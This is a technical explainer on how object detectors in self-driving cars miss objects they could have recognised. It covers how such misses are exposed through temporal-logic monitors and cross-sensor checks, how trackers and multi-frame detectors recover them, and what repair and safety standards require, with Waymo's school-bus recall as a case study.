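Engineers can also write the rule as a formula and check it with general-purpose software. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as □ for "in every frame" and ○ for "in the next frame". Timed Quality Temporal Logic, a version for perception systems, can also refer to each object's identity, class and confidence score. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks such formulas while a system runs, using an extension of this logic that can compare bounding boxes.

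A flicker rule with exceptions for people who leave the picture or pass behind something can take this form:

□ ∀p [ P(p) > 0.8 ∧ inside(p) ∧ ○ absent(p) ∧ ○○ present(p) → hidden(p) ]

- ∀p means "for every object p", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies".
- P(p) is the object's confidence score.
- inside(p) holds if its box is more than a chosen distance from every edge of the picture.
- absent(p) and present(p) refer to whether the frame contains an object with p's identity.
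- hidden(p) holds if another object's box overlaps p's box, either in the current frame or after moving across its place in the next one.

In words, if a confidently detected object away from the edges disappears for one frame and returns, something must have been in front of it. The limit of 0.8 and the exception for edges come from Balakrishnan and colleagues, whose rule requires a confidently detected object to have been present in the previous frame too. The exception for hidden objects comes from *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022). That paper's rule applies to any sudden disappearance, so it can raise an alarm as soon as the object is missed. Waiting for the object to return delays the alarm by one frame but gives stronger evidence that the object was real.

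This rule would miss the pedestrian at the kerb, because her detection scored 0.58 before it disappeared. Lowering the limit to 0.5 would include her detection, but also many weaker ones of things that were not pedestrians.

The exception for hidden objects is also crude. If she stands in front of a parked car, the two boxes overlap and the miss is not flagged, although she is in full view. If she walks behind a lamp-post and the detector has no class for lamp-posts, the rule raises a false alarm. Distances from lidar would help with both problems.

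Checking such rules is fast. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran their consistency rule in a driving simulator, and with ten objects in a frame, each check took about half a millisecond, well within the 33 milliseconds between frames. The time grows exponentially with the number of objects a formula compares at once, so more elaborate rules could be slow. They did not measure how often the alarms were right.

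Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied their rule for hidden objects to the human labels in KITTI, another collection of driving videos. The rule found inconsistent labels in 17 of the 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 pictures, it flagged three cars whose label, "largely occluded", conflicted with how the labellers had treated other hidden cars.

They also write a rule that an object should keep its class once it has one. In six KITTI frames covering a fifth of a second, a detector classified the same person as a cyclist, then a pedestrian, then a cyclist again. If Uber's software had kept treating the woman as one object, such a rule would have triggered repeated alarms in the seconds before the Tempe crash, though the alarms alone would not have made the car brake.

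### Comparing one sensor with another

Cross-sensor checks need no neighbouring frames. Kang and colleagues' agree assertion projects the lidar model's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image and counts those that no camera box overlaps. In Madala and Do's example, it would fire when the camera model loses the pedestrian whom the lidar has found. It also works on the nuScenes frames that are too far apart for the flicker assertion.

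Kang and colleagues' published function counts only the objects that the lidar model detects and the camera model misses. If the camera model detects a pedestrian that the lidar model misses, the function returns zero, so a developer would have to add the reverse check.

Again, disagreement between the models doesn't show which one is wrong. In one nuScenes frame, the camera model missed a car, while the lidar model drew too large a box around a truck. Kang and colleagues still used the lidar boxes as weak labels for the camera model. Its mAP rose from 10.6 to 14.1, so the lidar boxes were accurate enough overall to improve it.

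Even when both models work properly, one sensor may receive information that the other lacks. Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe a car that appears in two successive nuScenes camera frames but returns laser points only in the second. A lidar model has nothing to detect in the first frame, so missing the car there cannot be an unknown known for that model. If a vehicle with both sensors ignored the car, that error could be an unknown known for the vehicle.

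### What agreement cannot reveal

All these checks need at least two outputs that disagree. If the camera model misses the pedestrian in every frame and the lidar model misses her too, the checks won't detect the error.

A second sensor exposes fewer of the first sensor's errors when both tend to miss the same pedestrians. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians. If their failures are independent, the lidar detects 90% of the pedestrians the camera misses, which exposes those errors. If the lidar misses half of the pedestrians the camera misses, it exposes only 50% of the camera's errors.

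Consistency checks also miss errors that a model repeats, and automatic corrections can spread them. Suppose a detector calls a cyclist a pedestrian in four frames out of five. A weak label based on the most common class would then replace the one correct answer with the wrong one.

Some of these invisible errors may still be unknown knowns. The bird classifiers that Kirichenko and colleagues repaired had accurate features for birds, but the background overrode them. Such a classifier would probably make the same mistake in every frame of a video of a duck on grass, so checks for consistency over time would miss it.

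Changing the input can expose such errors. Kang and colleagues suggest assertions that repaint an object or add a little noise and check that the output stays the same. Replacing the grass behind the duck would work similarly, but the engineer would first have to suspect that the background matters.

### False alarms in newer monitors

Some newer monitors use a model's internal activations, so they can detect errors without needing two outputs that conflict. *TRIM* (2026) describes one that uses statistics of a three-dimensional detector's activations over several frames. An engineer chooses what share of errors the monitor should catch. For the best version, catching more errors steeply raises the false-alarm rate, which is the share of error-free cases it flags.

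| Share of errors caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

At 99%, every version had a false-alarm rate of at least 91.9%. Using several frames helped a little. At 80%, the comparable single-frame version had a false-alarm rate of 53.5%.

These rates are too high for a monitor that triggers the brakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of cases contain an error. If a monitor catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 50.2%, only about 8% of its alarms will be correct. This figure is not directly comparable with the 88% to 100% for model assertions, because Kang and colleagues wrote rules for conspicuous errors and did not measure what share of all model errors the rules caught. *TRIM* fixes that share in advance, so its monitor also has to flag errors that leave only faint signs. Setting the monitor's threshold also requires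 labelled errors, which model assertions don't need.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) avoids relying on boxes in another way. An image encoder turns each camera picture into a list of numbers, and the temporal rules refer to the distance between that list and the lists made from example pictures. Such a rule can apply even when a detector has drawn no box, but it still depends on which information the encoder preserves and how close a match the engineer requires.

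A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several failed checks. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests this on a monitor that checks whether a driving model's written reasoning matches the path it plans. The alarm sounds only if at least m of the last n checks fail, and the choice of m and n balances missed errors against false alarms. If each check had an independent 20% chance of failing wrongly, requiring three failures out of five would reduce the false alarm rate to about 6%. The test covered only 92 cases and did not examine whether acting on the alarms makes driving safer.

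Such a rule would also ignore a pedestrian who disappears for a single frame. That may be acceptable for the car's safety. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car only after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash, so a safety monitor could ignore a one-frame gap there. An engineer searching for unknown knowns would want to keep such gaps, because a brief gap between two confident detections is one of the clearest signs that the detector could recognise the object.

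## How can a system recover a missed object from neighbouring frames?

An engineer can find a missed object by looking for a brief gap between two confident detections, and a car's software can fill the gap using the frames before it. For example, if a pedestrian's boxes score 0.82, 0.79, 0.41 and 0.80 in four successive frames and the threshold is 0.6, the system misses the pedestrian only in the third frame.

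| Frame | Score | Centre of her box, in pixels from the left | Detector alone | With a tracker that uses weak boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 100 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| 2 | 0.79 | 104 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| 3 | 0.41 | 110 | Nothing | Pedestrian |
| 4 | 0.80 | 112 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |

When the third frame arrives, the car does not yet have the fourth, so it has to recover the person from the first two frames and the box that the threshold removed.

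### Predicting the next position

Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which estimates an object's position and velocity and keeps a measure of how uncertain those estimates are. For each new frame, it first makes a prediction:

predicted position = last position + velocity × time

If the detector supplies a matching box, the filter then corrects the prediction:

new position = predicted position + K × (detected position − predicted position)

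K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the detector's measurements. The pedestrian moves 4 pixels per frame, so the filter predicts that she will be at 108 in the third frame. The weak box is at 110. If P and R are equal, K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 109. When no box matches, the filter keeps its prediction and P grows, so the next detection gets more weight.

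### Matching the discarded box

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *ByteTrack*, describe a tracker that uses weak boxes instead of discarding them at once. It handles each frame as follows:

1. It separates the boxes that score above the threshold, 0.6 by default, from those that score below it.
2. It predicts where each existing track should be.
3. It matches the high-scoring boxes to the tracks, by their overlap with the predicted boxes or by appearance. It picks the set of pairs with the best total match, and in the main tests it rejects any pair with an IoU below 0.2.
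4. It matches the remaining tracks to the low-scoring boxes by overlap alone, because these boxes often contain blurred or half-hidden people whose appearance is unreliable.
5. It deletes the low-scoring boxes that match no track and starts new tracks from the high-scoring boxes that match none.
6. It keeps an unmatched track for 30 frames in case the object returns, but reports no box for it in the meantime.

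If the pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide, the weak box and the predicted box have an IoU of about 0.90, so the fourth step recovers her. The minimum IoU is only 0.2, so a box of the same size could be shifted 26 pixels sideways from the predicted box and still match. In a crowd, the tracker might therefore give her a neighbour's box.

A score of 0.41 is weak evidence by itself, because patches of background often score that high. The tracker adds evidence by predicting that a pedestrian should be at that spot. In some of the test videos, most of the low-scoring boxes were background, yet ByteTrack recovered more real people than false detections from them.

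To measure the gain, Zhang and colleagues compared ByteTrack with SORT, an older tracker that predicts positions in the same way but ignores the weak boxes. Their main measure was MOTA:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) / number of annotated boxes

An identity switch occurs when the tracker gives one person's number to someone else or gives the same person a new number. On street videos from the MOT17 benchmark, MOTA rose from 74.6% to 76.6%, and identity switches fell from 291 to 159. These videos contain about 54,000 annotated boxes, so the two-point gain means roughly 1,100 fewer errors. ByteTrack still missed 9,081 boxes, some of them around people who were completely hidden.

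Zhang and colleagues also added the method to nine other trackers. Identity switches fell for all nine, and MOTA rose in all but one of the combinations they tried.

Prediction worked much worse on BDD100K, a set of dashcam videos where the camera moves a lot and the annotated frames are far apart. Zhang and colleagues dropped the Kalman filter for this dataset. Matching the high-scoring boxes by appearance instead of overlap raised the average MOTA across classes from 39.4% to 45.5%.

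#### Using later frames

Software that works on recordings can also use the fourth frame. The pedestrian's centre is at 104 in the second frame and 112 in the fourth, so a straight line between them puts her at 108 in the third. *KLDrive* (2026), a system that answers questions about driving scenes, fills short gaps this way. The tracker in NVIDIA's *Foundation4D* (2026) makes two passes through a recording. The first builds short, conservative tracks and fills their gaps, and the second reconnects the remaining fragments.

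Filling gaps of up to 20 frames cut ByteTrack's misses from 9,081 to 7,606 and raised its false alarms from 3,358 to 3,941. Extending the limit to 30 frames removed another 269 misses but added 296 false alarms. A moving car cannot use this method to decide whether to brake, because the method can fill in a missed object only after a later frame arrives.

### When the detector proposes no box

If the detector proposes no box near the pedestrian in the third frame, ByteTrack has nothing to match. The software can still estimate the probability that she is there. Suppose the earlier frames put that probability at 0.95. Suppose also that the detector misses 10% of the pedestrians who are present, and reports nothing in 98% of the cases where nobody is there. Bayes' rule then gives

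after one miss: (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.66

after two misses: (0.66 × 0.1) / (0.66 × 0.1 + 0.34 × 0.98) ≈ 0.17

Software that reports a person only when she is more likely present than absent would keep reporting her after the first missed detection and stop after the second.

That is probably too soon, because the calculation treats the second miss as independent of the first. If blur or a lamp-post made the detector miss her, the same cause will usually still be there a thirtieth of a second later. A second miss is then likely even if she hasn't moved, so it is weak evidence that she has gone.

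The consistency scores that Tung and colleagues measured give an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a detector finds 90% of objects and has a consistency of 0.97. In 1,000 pairs of adjacent frames, it misses an object in the first frame 100 times, and finds it in the next frame in only 15 of those cases. After one miss, it therefore misses again 85% of the time. Using 0.85 for the second miss gives

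(0.66 × 0.85) / (0.66 × 0.85 + 0.34 × 0.98) ≈ 0.63

The second miss barely changes the probability. At this rate, the probability would take about 16 misses after the first, or half a second of video, to fall to 0.17.

The 85% figure is probably too high for a pedestrian whom the detector found a moment ago, because it includes objects that the detector never finds. She may also walk out of view between frames, which the calculation does not account for. The right answer should therefore lie between the results of the two calculations. The monitor in *TRIM* did slightly better with several frames than with one, which is some evidence that misses have lasting causes.

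If the car stops tracking a person who is probably still there, the error is an unknown known. The car in Tempe made a related mistake when its software reclassified an object and discarded its earlier positions.

### Albireo's rescue rule

Taherin and colleagues use a fixed limit instead of calculating a probability. Their system, Albireo, saves energy by skipping the detector on frames where it can predict the boxes well enough. When the detector does run and misses an object that Albireo is tracking, Albireo reports the predicted box anyway, provided that

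- the object's last real detection scored at least 0.5, and
- Albireo has not already rescued the object twice in a row.

The pedestrian's last real score was 0.79, so Albireo would rescue her. A rescue does not correct the Kalman filter, so the filter's uncertainty keeps growing and the software runs the detector again sooner. The software removes the object after a third miss in a row.

In pilot tests, limits of five or eight frames reduced accuracy because stale boxes persisted. The frames were a fifth of a second apart, so two frames last 0.4 seconds and eight last 1.6 seconds. If a pedestrian walking at 1.3 metres a second stops just as the detector loses her, the prediction will be about half a metre off after two frames and two metres off after eight. Taherin and colleagues advise setting the limit as a short time rather than a fixed number of frames. At thirty frames a second, 0.4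 seconds would be 12 frames, which is closer to the calculation with correlated misses than to the one that drops her after two frames.

These are the results for the detector YOLO26x on dashcam video, with accuracy measured at an IoU of 0.5.

| Method | Frames on which the detector did not run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on every frame | 0% | 0.609 |
| Detector on every second frame, with the old boxes repeated | 50% | 0.523 |
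| Albireo without rescue | 26.3% | 0.577 |
| Albireo with rescue | 19.3% | 0.617 |

With rescue, Albireo was slightly more accurate than the detector running on every frame, and it used 14% to 18% less energy, depending on the computer. With the two other detectors, it was 0.5 to 1.2 points less accurate than the same detectors running on every frame. Rescue therefore mainly made up for the accuracy lost by skipping frames. Measuring how much it helps against flicker alone would require running the detector on every frame and adding rescue, which none of these versions does.

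Albireo's predicted boxes also fit less tightly than those from detectors running on every frame. It scored 3.7 to 4.8 points lower on a stricter measure that averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Rescue probably did not cause this gap, because adding it raised the score from 0.407 to 0.433, although that version also ran the detector more often.

### Detectors that combine several frames

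A tracker needs boxes from a detector, so it cannot help when no single frame contains enough evidence for the detector to report one. A multi-frame detector combines information from several frames before deciding which boxes to report.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a pedestrian stands at a certain spot, and the evidence in each frame multiplies the odds by 5. One frame raises the probability to 21%, which is too low to report her. Three frames raise it to 87% if their errors are independent. A single-frame detector that misses her may therefore not have had enough information, even though the car's three frames together contained it.

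The simplest multi-frame detectors combine sensor data from earlier frames with data from the current frame. According to *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026), they usually outperform their single-frame counterparts. The paper's own detector used four frames and beat others that used up to 99, but it also used a reconstruction of the scene, so the comparison doesn't show that four frames are enough.

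Joining frames is harder when objects move. Distant objects leave so little evidence in each frame that the detector has to accumulate several, but fast objects move so far between frames that their features no longer line up. *Horizon3D* (2026), which combines radar and cameras, addresses this by shifting the older features to account for both the car's movement and the object's velocity.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PQR3D*, present a current camera-based driving detector that does this object by object. It represents each possible object as a query, a list of numbers that includes an estimated position, size, heading and velocity. To analyse a frame, it takes these steps:

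1. It starts with an earlier frame and refines a set of queries using the camera images.
2. It moves each query to where the object should be in the next frame.
3. It keeps the queries with the highest scores and adds fresh ones, so that it can also find new objects.
4. It refines the combined set and repeats the process until it reaches the frame in question.

The second step uses this formula:

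new position = E × old position + velocity × time

E converts a position measured from the car's old location into one measured from its new location. Suppose the car is driving at 10 metres a second behind a vehicle that is 20 metres ahead and driving at 8 metres a second, and the frames are half a second apart. Between frames, the car advances 5 metres and the vehicle 4, so the query moves to 20 − 5 + 4 = 19 metres ahead of the car.

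Passing queries forward raised mAP from 45.3 to 46.5. The version without query passing already used images from several frames, so the 1.2-point gain doesn't measure the full benefit of using several frames instead of one. In one example, the detector found a distant vehicle that an earlier model, SparseBEV, missed. The version with the best test score, 64.9, also used later frames, which aren't available to a car as it drives.

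*CycleBEV* (2026) compares single-frame and multi-frame versions of BEVFormer, an older model that labels a map of the car's surroundings. The multi-frame version did better on vehicles and pedestrians but worse on drivable road. The paper suggests this is because road surface has few distinctive features to match between frames.

Multi-frame detectors can also retain information that a tracker's boxes leave out. In *ExQuery*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what their driving detector should carry from one frame to the next. It reached 39.1 mAP when it carried only each object's estimated class, position, size, heading and velocity, 37.8 when it carried only the stored features, and 41.7 when it carried both. The features therefore contained useful information that the explicit estimates lacked. The complete detector took 18.5 milliseconds per frame, compared with 14.9 for the detector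 it extends.

### What recovery costs

#### Objects that have gone

A system that remembers earlier detections can keep reporting a pedestrian after she has left. Albireo gives a recovered box the score of the object's last real detection, so a planner that receives only boxes and scores cannot distinguish it from a detection in the current frame. *KLDrive* marks which objects it observed directly and which it filled in, so a planner could slow down for a remembered pedestrian without braking as hard as for one in plain view.

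Multi-frame detectors can also carry errors forward. Ye and colleagues warn that when a detector keeps its memory throughout a video, inaccurate queries from earlier frames can affect later predictions. Their detector discards its queries after each target frame and starts again from a short window of frames, which limits how long such an error can last.

#### Late recognition of new objects

To avoid tracking every false alarm, many trackers report a new object only after several matches. If a tracker needs three matches at five frames a second, it reports a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the detector first finds her. A car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres in that time. At thirty frames a second, the car travels less than a metre before the tracker reports her.

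Skipping frames adds to the delay. When Albireo is already tracking something, it may miss a new pedestrian until it next runs the detector. At five frames a second, its limits allow it to rely on predictions for almost three seconds, but it skipped only about a fifth of the frames, so the usual delay must be much shorter.

ByteTrack is also limited to starting tracks from boxes that score above the threshold. If the pedestrian's four scores were all 0.41, it would never report her, however well the boxes lined up.

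#### A weakness that stays in the detector

Recovery changes the system's output but not the detector's weights. It can also hide the detector's misses from engineers. If the tracker fills every short gap, a flicker assertion that checks the tracker's output won't flag any of them. Engineers can avoid this by checking the detector's own output and recording each object the tracker recovers.

The weakness matters most when the tracker has no earlier detections of an object. If blur makes the detector miss a pedestrian in the third frame, similar blur can make it miss someone who has just stepped out from behind a van. The tracker has no earlier position for that person, so it cannot fill in the missed detection.

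## Does exposing a failure turn it into a known known?

When an engineer reviews the video and notices that the detector lost the pedestrian at the kerb, the error is out in the open. Madala and Do claim that an unknown known, "when exposed and analyzed", becomes a known known. That could mean any of three things:

1. The engineers know that the error occurs.
2. They know what causes it.
3. The model, or the car around it, no longer makes it.

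Looking at the frame gives the engineers only the first. If someone replays the frame, the detector will miss the pedestrian again. The frame doesn't show the cause either, because blur, a one-pixel shift or a slightly high threshold could each leave her out of the final list. Madala and Do partly allow for this by adding "and analyzed". But even a perfect analysis changes only what the engineers know, and the pedestrian becomes a known known for the detector only when the detector marks her.

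Engineers can also get these results in a different order, or get one without the others. Retraining on more pictures may remove an error that nobody has explained. Engineers may also know the cause of an error but have only a weak remedy. Zhang found in 2019 that downsampling makes classifiers sensitive to small shifts in an image, but his remedy, blurring before downsampling, only partly fixed the problem in detectors.

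In 2026 Waymo's robotaxis sometimes drove at speed into construction zones on freeways. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, that it had restricted freeway driving until it could identify the root causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. If a car recognised the zone but ranked another hazard above it, the error could be an unknown known for the vehicle. If the car never recognised the zone, the error could be an unknown known only if someone showed that the car's sensors or models had the information.

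### From one frame to a repair

Suppose the engineers want to repair the detector that lost the pedestrian. They would need to do roughly the following.

1. **Log the error.** They save the frame and its neighbours, all the candidate boxes with their scores, the tracker's state and the software version. The final list of boxes is not enough, because it leaves out the rejected candidates.
2. **Reproduce it.** They run the same version on the stored frame. If the detector misses her again, they have a repeatable test. If it finds her, something other than the picture may have changed, such as the order of the arithmetic.
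3. **Find the cause.** They change one thing at a time. If sharpening the frame brings her back and shifting it doesn't, blur is a likely cause. A score of 0.46 needs only a small push to reach 0.5, so they should repeat the test on other frames before believing it.
4. **Collect similar cases.** If blur is the cause, they need blurred pedestrians in many places, and not just more pictures of this kerb. They set some of these aside for the final test, preferably from different drives.
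5. **Retrain or redesign.** Madala and Do mention both adding examples to the training data and bringing in another model or sensor. A tracker that bridges the gap would repair the car's output but leave the detector as it was.
6. **Test on new cases.** They run the changed system on the cases they set aside, and also on ordinary scenes that the old version handled correctly.

The last step can require dozens of new scenes. Suppose the old detector missed the pedestrian in 4% of such scenes. If the scenes are independent, the same detector, unrepaired, would still have a 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 13% chance of getting through 50 new ones without a miss. It takes about 75 scenes to bring that chance below 5%. Fifty frames from one video would be much weaker evidence, since a detector tends to succeed or fail on neighbouring frames together.

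Replaying the original failure is useful, but it is the easiest test to pass. Uber reran the data from the Tempe crash on software it had changed in response to that crash. The rerun didn't measure how often the new software would mishandle other people crossing mid-block.

### Training on flicker

Collecting similar cases is expensive if a person has to find and label them. Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection*, automated it by running trained detectors on unlabelled video and looking for flicker. They collected two kinds of hard example, meaning an input that the detector gets wrong or is likely to get wrong:

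- A hard positive is a frame in which the detector misses an object that it finds in the frames on either side.
- A hard negative is a detection that appears in one frame and has no match in the frames around it, which makes it a probable false alarm.

The hard positives are close to Madala and Do's definition of an unknown known, although some will be objects that something briefly hid.

To find hard negatives, the software took each detection with a score of at least 0.8 and searched for the most similar image patch within five frames on either side. If every detection had an IoU below 0.2 with that patch, the software counted the original detection as isolated. To find hard positives, it linked the detections into tracks and then looked for single frames where a track had no detection.

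For pedestrians, Jin and colleagues ran a Faster R-CNN detector on 40 YouTube videos of driving and walking, about 20 hours in all, and found 42,914 frames with hard positives and 14,967 with hard negatives. When they checked samples by hand, about 83% of the hard positives for pedestrians and 94% of those for faces were correct. The pedestrian hard negatives were less reliable. Of the 328 they inspected, 244 were background and 21 were ambiguous. The other 63, nearly a fifth, were apparently real people, and training on them as negatives would teach the detector to ignore pedestrians.

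They then trained the detector further on the mined frames and its original 128,419 labelled pictures, and tested it on separate driving videos. They measured the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of pedestrians missed over a range of false-alarm levels, so lower is better.

| Training | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Original detector | 23.83% |
| Original pictures, trained for longer | 22.4% |
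| With hard positives | 19.44% |
| With hard negatives | 18.78% |
| With both | 18.72% |

Longer training alone accounts for 1.4 points of the improvement, so the hard positives contributed about 3 points. Jin and colleagues also tried the hard-negative frames with the suspected false alarms labelled as real pedestrians. This change helped only a little, so the corrected labels must have mattered more than the extra video. They didn't run the matching control for hard positives, which would have used the same frames with the gaps left unfilled.

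The results were less consistent elsewhere. On SDS-RCNN, a stronger pedestrian detector, hard positives gave the best miss rate, 8.71%, and adding hard negatives worsened it to 9.12%. Hard negatives alone removed some false alarms but made the detector miss more people, perhaps because so many of the "negatives" were people. For faces, Faster R-CNN's average precision on the easy pictures was 0.921 with hard positives, compared with 0.910 after longer training on the original data. Hard positives made no difference on the hardest pictures. The mined examples made RetinaNet slightly worse. Jin and colleagues suspect that its training method is the cause, because it gives extra weight to examples the detector gets wrong and so would amplify any wrong labels.

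The retrained pedestrian detectors did improve on new cases. But Jin and colleagues don't report how often those detectors flickered, or whether the detectors found the people in the frames that had exposed the errors. The researchers also didn't need to know why the original detector had missed those people. Of the three results above, they had the first for thousands of frames, mostly skipped the second, and showed the third only as a lower average.

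Kang and colleagues' weak labels for flickering vehicles also improved a detector without human labels, but both experiments used detectors that are now old. It is unclear how much the method would help a detector from 2026. If its detections flicker less, the same video will yield fewer hard positives, and a larger share of them may be people who were actually hidden. In newer models, retraining can still help beyond the training examples, at least when the labels are correct. When Zhang retrained a small part of Qwen3-VL-8B on one matching task, the model also improved on another that was not used in the retraining.

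### Updates that break what worked

Retraining changes weights that the model uses for every input, so it can damage answers that were already right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such a case a negative flip: the old model classified an input correctly and the new one gets it wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Accuracy reveals only the difference between the two:

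change in accuracy = share of positive flips − share of negative flips

If an update raises a detector's success rate from 90% to 92% on 10,000 pedestrians, the number it misses falls from 1,000 to 800. The same two-point gain could mean that the new version finds 200 more people and still finds everyone the old one did, or that it finds all 1,000 people the old version missed but misses 800 others. If the two versions' errors were independent, the new version would find 920 of the people the old one missed, and it would miss 720 people the old one found (0.9 × 0.08 = 7.2% of the pedestrians).

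*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) attributes this to ordinary training, which lowers the average error over all the examples without constraining the error on any particular one. The paper also describes a second kind of damage, in which an update makes a model easier to fool with deliberately altered inputs that the old version resisted.

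One remedy is distillation, in which a new model learns partly by imitating an old one. Plain distillation also passes on the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore give more weight to the examples that the old model got right, a method they call focal distillation. In outline, training minimises

ordinary error + Σ w(x) × difference between the old and new outputs on x

where w(x) is larger if the old model was right about x. They found that imitating an ensemble (several networks whose outputs are combined) reduced negative flips further without affecting the new model's accuracy. A likely reason is that the ensemble averages out each network's quirks. The problem has not gone away, and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) is a recent attempt at it.

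A negative flip is not necessarily an unknown known. The old detector's success shows that the picture contained enough information to mark the pedestrian, but the new detector has different weights and may not extract it. Negative flips are still good candidates, and developers can find them easily by running both versions on the same labelled frames. They can also run both on unlabelled video and inspect the disagreements, but then they have to work out which version is wrong.

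### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

A detector that misses someone may have no broken parts. ISO 26262, the usual safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions and does not cover it. ISO 21448 does, and sorts driving scenarios into four numbered areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to enlarge Area 1 and shrink Areas 2 and 3. "Known" mostly means known to the engineers. A scene in which blur makes the car miss a pedestrian starts in Area 3. It moves to Area 2 when the engineers log and reproduce the miss, and to Area 1 only after they fix it. This scheme describes exposure better than Madala and Do's claim does, because it separates finding a hazard from removing it. However, it doesn't distinguish failures whose cause is understood from those whose cause is not, so Area 2 can contain both.

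UL 4600 covers the safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Its feedback loops are meant to keep that argument up to date. Engineers record unexpected events on the road, change the design where necessary, and keep monitoring. Madala and Do explain that the standards are written on the assumption that nobody can identify every unknown in advance. Developers instead have to show that unknowns are rare and that they have a way to learn from each one. For the flickering detector, developers could learn from a record of the gaps that its tracker fills.

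Madala and Do used the 2019 version of ISO 21448, which was a preliminary specification, and the 2020 edition of UL 4600. ISO replaced its specification with a full standard in 2022, and UL 4600 has had later editions, so the current wording may differ.

A software update can also move a scenario from Area 1 back to Area 3, by turning a scene the car used to handle into a hazard nobody has noticed yet. Something like this happened to Waymo.

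### Waymo's school-bus repair

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo describes the fault and the repair in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do |
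| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeds |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and identify the behaviour |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on an urgent software fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

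The cars had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove off to clear the way. The rule predated the August release, but only the new predictions triggered it in these encounters. In effect, this was a negative flip in a whole driving system, because changing one component spoiled behaviour that had depended on it.

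By Waymo's account, the car was already stopping for the bus, but a mistaken prediction took priority over its reason to stay put. That looks like an unknown known for the vehicle, although the report does not specify whether the software had recognised the lights, the stop arm or merely a bus at that moment. A later recall involves a similar fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross.

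By the end of October 2025, Waymo's engineers knew about the error and had an explanation for it. The fix followed from that explanation and stopped the software from ranking "don't block the bus" above "stay stopped for the bus". The same release included other changes to behaviour around school buses. Waymo validated the fix before installing it, but exposure and analysis were not enough to end the problem.

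#### After the fix

Waymo's remedy did not stop its vehicles' school bus safety violations. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, because most of the incidents identified in its investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

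The first signs of trouble came while Waymo was still installing the fix. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had a suitable fix and planned a recall. The email cites 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, in School Transportation News, reports that five violations there came after a letter Waymo sent on 5 November. The district concluded that the updates weren't working and demanded that Waymo stop driving during school runs. It is unclear whether the fix failed in those five cases, because installation took until 17 November and some of the cars may not have had it yet. Late installation can't explain incidents after that date.

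The repair may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was on the road for about two months, while the period after the repair lasted almost a year. If, hypothetically, there were 20 incidents in the 9 weeks before the repair and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it, most incidents would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to about 0.9. A fair comparison needs the number of school buses the cars met in each period, which NHTSA's summary doesn't give. Closer attention from school districts could also have raised the number of reports.

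Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, and schools are closed for much of the summer. In the recall report, Waymo counted 12 citations related to the fault up to 14 November 2025, fewer than the 19 incidents that Austin alone documented that month.

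Incidents could have continued even if the diagnosis was correct. The new priority rule may not have covered every situation in which the software classified the car as being in the way. A later release may have introduced another fault. Or cars may have been passing buses for more than one reason from the start, and the fix removed only one. The pass in Austin on 12 January 2026, in which a remote worker wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals, may be an example of this last possibility. It ended with the same violation, but the NTSB account does not indicate that the car passed the bus to get out of its way.

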